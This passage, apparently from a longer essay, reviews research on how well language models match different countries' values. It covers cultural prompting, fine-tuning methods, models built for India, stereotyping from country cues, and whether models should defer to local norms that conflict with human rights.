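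The second study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), covered eight models and six countries. Cultural prompting cut the models' average distance to India from 159 to 124 and to the United States from 128 to 112. It also brought them 17% closer to China and 19% closer to Japan. But it increased the distance to Iran by about 4% and to France from 164 to 186. Every model that answered as a French person was closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was 209 from France and 60 from the United States. Tao and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's answers moved further from Finland's when they told it to answer as a Finn.

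Results also varied between models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance to the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792, while Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six.

The exact distances are not very reliable. With no country named, DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 69 in one study and 97 in the other. The studies worded their questions differently, and Luther and Brown shifted each dimension by a constant chosen to centre that study's scores. They also simulated only 20 surveys per condition in the first study and 50 in the second. Large changes, such as the one for China, are more believable than small ones.

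Like the Chinese models that Sukiennik and colleagues tested, both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China, whatever the language and prompt. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also found American values in Chinese models. On a questionnaire about morals, however, those models shifted towards Chinese participants more readily than American models did when given a Chinese persona or Chinese prompts. A developer's country may affect how well a model adapts more than it affects the model's default values.

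The way a prompt mentions a country also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared three ways on 101 survey questions. When the prompt named no country, GPT-5.4's average distance from a country's answers was 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance fell to 0.336 when the prompt said the *user* came from the country, to 0.313 when the model played someone from there, and to 0.270 when it predicted how such a person would answer. Gemini and Qwen followed the same order, while Claude did about equally well with all three. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen can therefore predict a country's opinions better than they adapt to a user from it. This may not be a fault, since a user who mentions being from Jordan hasn't asked for the average Jordanian's opinion.

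### Training on different answers

Developers can also train a model to use what it knows. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, did this with a method called CultureSPA, which makes its training data from the model's own answers:

1. The model writes about 13,000 new questions modelled on 260 from the World Values Survey.
2. It answers each one with no country named, then again as a person from each of 18 countries.
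3. The researchers keep an answer only if naming the country changed it.
4. They fine-tune the model on these answers, about 62,000 in all.

Step 3 assumes that an answer that never changes reflects the model's default more than it reflects any culture. When the researchers trained on unchanged answers instead, alignment with Asian and African countries got worse.

For Llama 3 8B, the average score was 62.29 with no country named, 66.22 with cultural prompting and 68.01 after training. A model that gave every country's most common answer to every question would score 100. Prompting alone produced more than two thirds of the gain. The 68.01 comes from a version trained on answers written with a longer prompt, which asked the model to consider how the culture relates to others. With that longer prompt, the untrained model scored 67.50, and training added at most 0.27.

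This training added no new information about any country, so the gain supports the idea that models underuse what they have learned. The training also didn't correct the models' mistakes. If a model has learned a stereotype about Ethiopians, naming Ethiopia will change its answer, and step 3 will keep the stereotype.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to turn the survey responses of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples. Each contains a dilemma, a reply that fits a respondent's values and one that doesn't. The researchers then preference-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and tested them on dilemmas scored against GLOBE, an international study of managers' values.

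Training reduced the error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India), while telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by only 1% to 6%. For India, the researchers also trained on an equal amount of data made from invented personas, which reduced the error by 7%, compared with 18% for the data based on survey answers. The real answers evidently supplied something the models lacked, so the mismatch can't be caused entirely by a failure to use existing knowledge.

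People noticed the difference in some countries. In blind comparisons with the original model, Indian evaluators judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country 72% of the time, and Japanese evaluators 71%. Brazilian evaluators did so 58% of the time, which could be chance. The researchers chose the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so users would probably notice less difference in ordinary conversations.

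The five trained models also differed from each other far less than the five countries did, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries. Some of the improvement for India may therefore come from a general move away from the original model's defaults rather than from anything specifically Indian.

### What raters get to choose from

Recruiting raters from more countries may achieve little if all the answers they see are alike. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but a religious rater who sees four secular replies can't express that preference.

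In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between replies to everyday requests. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and the replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to a request, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

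When the researchers asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the share of sets that included a traditional reply rose to 60%. From these replies, standard training methods could learn preferences that they had failed to learn from PRISM, whose replies came from 21 models. This suggests that models can express such values but rarely do so unprompted, which leaves preference tuning with little to reinforce.

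Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Its effect on cultural fit is less certain. When the *PLURAL* team trained Llama on the dataset, the error fell moderately for India but not for Brazil.

### Models built for one country

Companies and research groups in several countries now train models on local-language text. If a shortage of such text were the main cause of the mismatch, these models should fit local values better. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for India with six global ones and found that the Indian models fit local values no better. When no country was named, every Indian model's answers were farther from India on the cultural map than the average American's.

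One survey question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern. Among Indians, 53% called it good and 28% called it bad. Sarvam-M, the Indian model that did best on the map, answered "very bad" 98% of the time. That answer doesn't reflect Indian opinion, though many people would welcome it.

Developers made several of these models by training global ones further, so each can be compared directly with its original. On 46 questions about Indian customs, accuracy fell from 57% for Llama 2 to 45% for Gajendra and from 81% for Mistral to 79% for Sarvam-M, but rose from 50% for Gemma to 53% for Aryabhatta. Training on more text in Indian languages had taught the models to write those languages but had not reliably taught them about India.

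The researchers blame a shortage of text about Indian life, especially in pretraining data. Their results are consistent with this but don't test it, because they did not pretrain a model on a different mix of text. Most of the Indian models are also small, and the main tests were in English.

### Involving the community

Members of a community can help choose the training data, the answers that raters compare, and the tests a model must pass. The experiments comparing survey answers with invented personas, and those using more varied sets of replies, give some support for involving them in the first two. The clearest evidence for involving them in choosing tests is the study of illustrated African stories, where AI judges rated the Mozambican stories far more highly than the community's own raters did.

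In the projects that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied, developers relied on local specialists to define what counted as a correct answer. The researchers conclude that this work mattered more to safe and effective results than technical expertise did. But nobody built the same service both with and without local participation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Participation also costs more than adding a line to a prompt, so a company that serves a hundred countries will be tempted to only name the user's country in the prompt.

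### When a model answers from a stereotype

Naming a user's country can lead a model to stereotype it. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write stories in several languages, with and without a sentence saying where the user lived. The stories written with that sentence were more alike, and an AI judge rated them more stereotypical.

Changing the model's internal state worked better. The researchers steered the model much as Schut and colleagues had, using the difference between its internal vectors for prompts with and without a country. This made the stories more local and kept them as varied as before. A developer could do this, though ordinary users can't.

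In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 real survey respondents, listing details such as age, education, occupation and continent. The models then answered 55 questions about values for each person. For five of the seven models, the profiles raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. The correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.336 to 0.605 for Llama 3.1 70B.

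But for most respondents, the model's answers were closer to their group's typical answers than the respondent's own answers were. This was true for 81% of respondents with GPT-5.1 and 83% with Qwen2.5-72B. If the model's answers were those of another random member of the group, the figure would be about 50%.

Some of this is unavoidable. When a model knows nothing else about a person, their group's typical answer is a sensible guess, for the same reason that midpoint answers can raise a model's score. The harm comes when the model treats the guess as the person's own view, because the guess is least accurate for people who disagree most with their group.

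Giving the models a conversation with the person instead of a profile reduced GPT-5.1's figure from 81% to 32%. Its answers became less stereotyped but didn't match the individual's better. Their correlation with people's own answers fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, lower than when the model had no information about the person. The conversations may have revealed little about a person's religion or politics, because they were about careers or investments and AI models had written them.

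In the advice audit, adding "I am from..." also made answers less individualist on average. The audit doesn't show whether this change suited the people who would have received the advice.

### Should a model match local norms?

Few people would object if a chatbot learned that the eldest child's district has no care homes, or how families there raise a delicate subject. Matching *values* is more contentious because it would mean giving the relatives' idea of duty more weight in the advice itself.

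There are good reasons to do so. The user has to live among these relatives afterwards, and a plan that ignores their expectations may fail however well it suits the user's ambitions. Advice that treats the parents' care as an obstacle also shows little respect for people who see it as part of a good life. And communities usually settle their norms by arguing among themselves. A few foreign companies have no obvious right to tilt that argument, but they may do so just by leaving their models unchanged, if those models lean individualist.

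The most serious objection to reducing the mismatch is that some norms conflict with human rights. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave survey questions to five older models and had three AI judges check the answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. They report that models less aligned with WEIRD countries were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. BLOOM, for instance, agreed that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man".

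Their figures show only a weak pattern. Under the Universal Declaration, the violation rate was 13.9% for GPT-3.5, which they call the most WEIRD model, and 14.0% for Qwen, one of the least WEIRD. Under the Southeast Asian charter, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of any model. Some of the "violations" are also doubtful. For example, the judges flagged the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, although this answer describes an abuse without approving of it.

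The conflict is still real, and it is clearer in the human survey answers than in the models' answers. Zhou and colleagues note that only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan said a man is never justified in beating his wife. A model that matched opinion there would usually decline to condemn it. *PLURAL* contains replies arguing that men have more right to a job than women, because some respondents believed this. The researchers leave others to decide what to do with such data.

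The African, Arab and Southeast Asian human rights charters also affirm dignity and equality, which weakens the objection that human rights are a Western standard. The charters do differ in emphasis, and the African one, for example, gives more weight to the rights of groups. A developer who refuses to endorse wife-beating in Tajikistan is therefore not simply imposing American values, and can still defer to local custom on most other subjects.

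Because communities include dissenters, matching the majority view can cause problems even where no rights are at stake. Zhang and colleagues found some people with traditional preferences and others with secular ones in all five countries they surveyed, so matching the majority anywhere would fail many users. It could also slow changes in norms, which often shift when people question them. Some users, such as an eldest child who doubts the relatives' view, also want an outside opinion.

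Someone also has to decide what the local norm is. The answer from a national survey might differ from that of a government, a religious leader or a women's group. A company that asks only the government may get an account of "national values" that suits the government. Involving community members doesn't remove this problem, since those who take part may not speak for those who were not invited.

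### Following the person

One option is for the chatbot to offer several views. It could explain how the relatives are likely to see the job abroad, how someone who put the child's career first would see it, and what arrangements might satisfy both. This gives dissenters an alternative without hiding the community's view. It suits a decision that someone can think over, but a grieving person who wants comfort doesn't need a list of religious and secular perspectives.

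Another way to reduce the mismatch is for the chatbot to ask users about their circumstances. It would learn more from the answer to "How much say do your parents and siblings have in this?" than from the user's nationality. But depending on their culture, some users, like the guest in Markus and Kitayama's sandwich example, may expect a chatbot to work out what they want without asking. The chatbot also still needs cultural knowledge, because users can't mention a taboo they don't know about.

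Orlowski and colleagues argue that a chatbot should base its answers on the context and intent the user expresses or implies. If so, what a person says should count for more than survey results for their country. The chatbot can still start from the national average as a guess, but it should drop that guess as soon as the user gives it a reason to.

Putting the person before the group need not be an individualist rule, though a critic could argue that it is. A user who wants the family to decide can say so, and the chatbot would then help the family decide. The rule only prevents the chatbot from assuming that everyone from a certain country wants this.

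A user's wishes also can't settle every case, because they may affect someone else. The survey that Zhou and colleagues used includes the statement that a man should know where his wife is all the time. If a husband who believes this asks a chatbot to help him track his wife's phone, the chatbot should refuse, even if his neighbours share his view.
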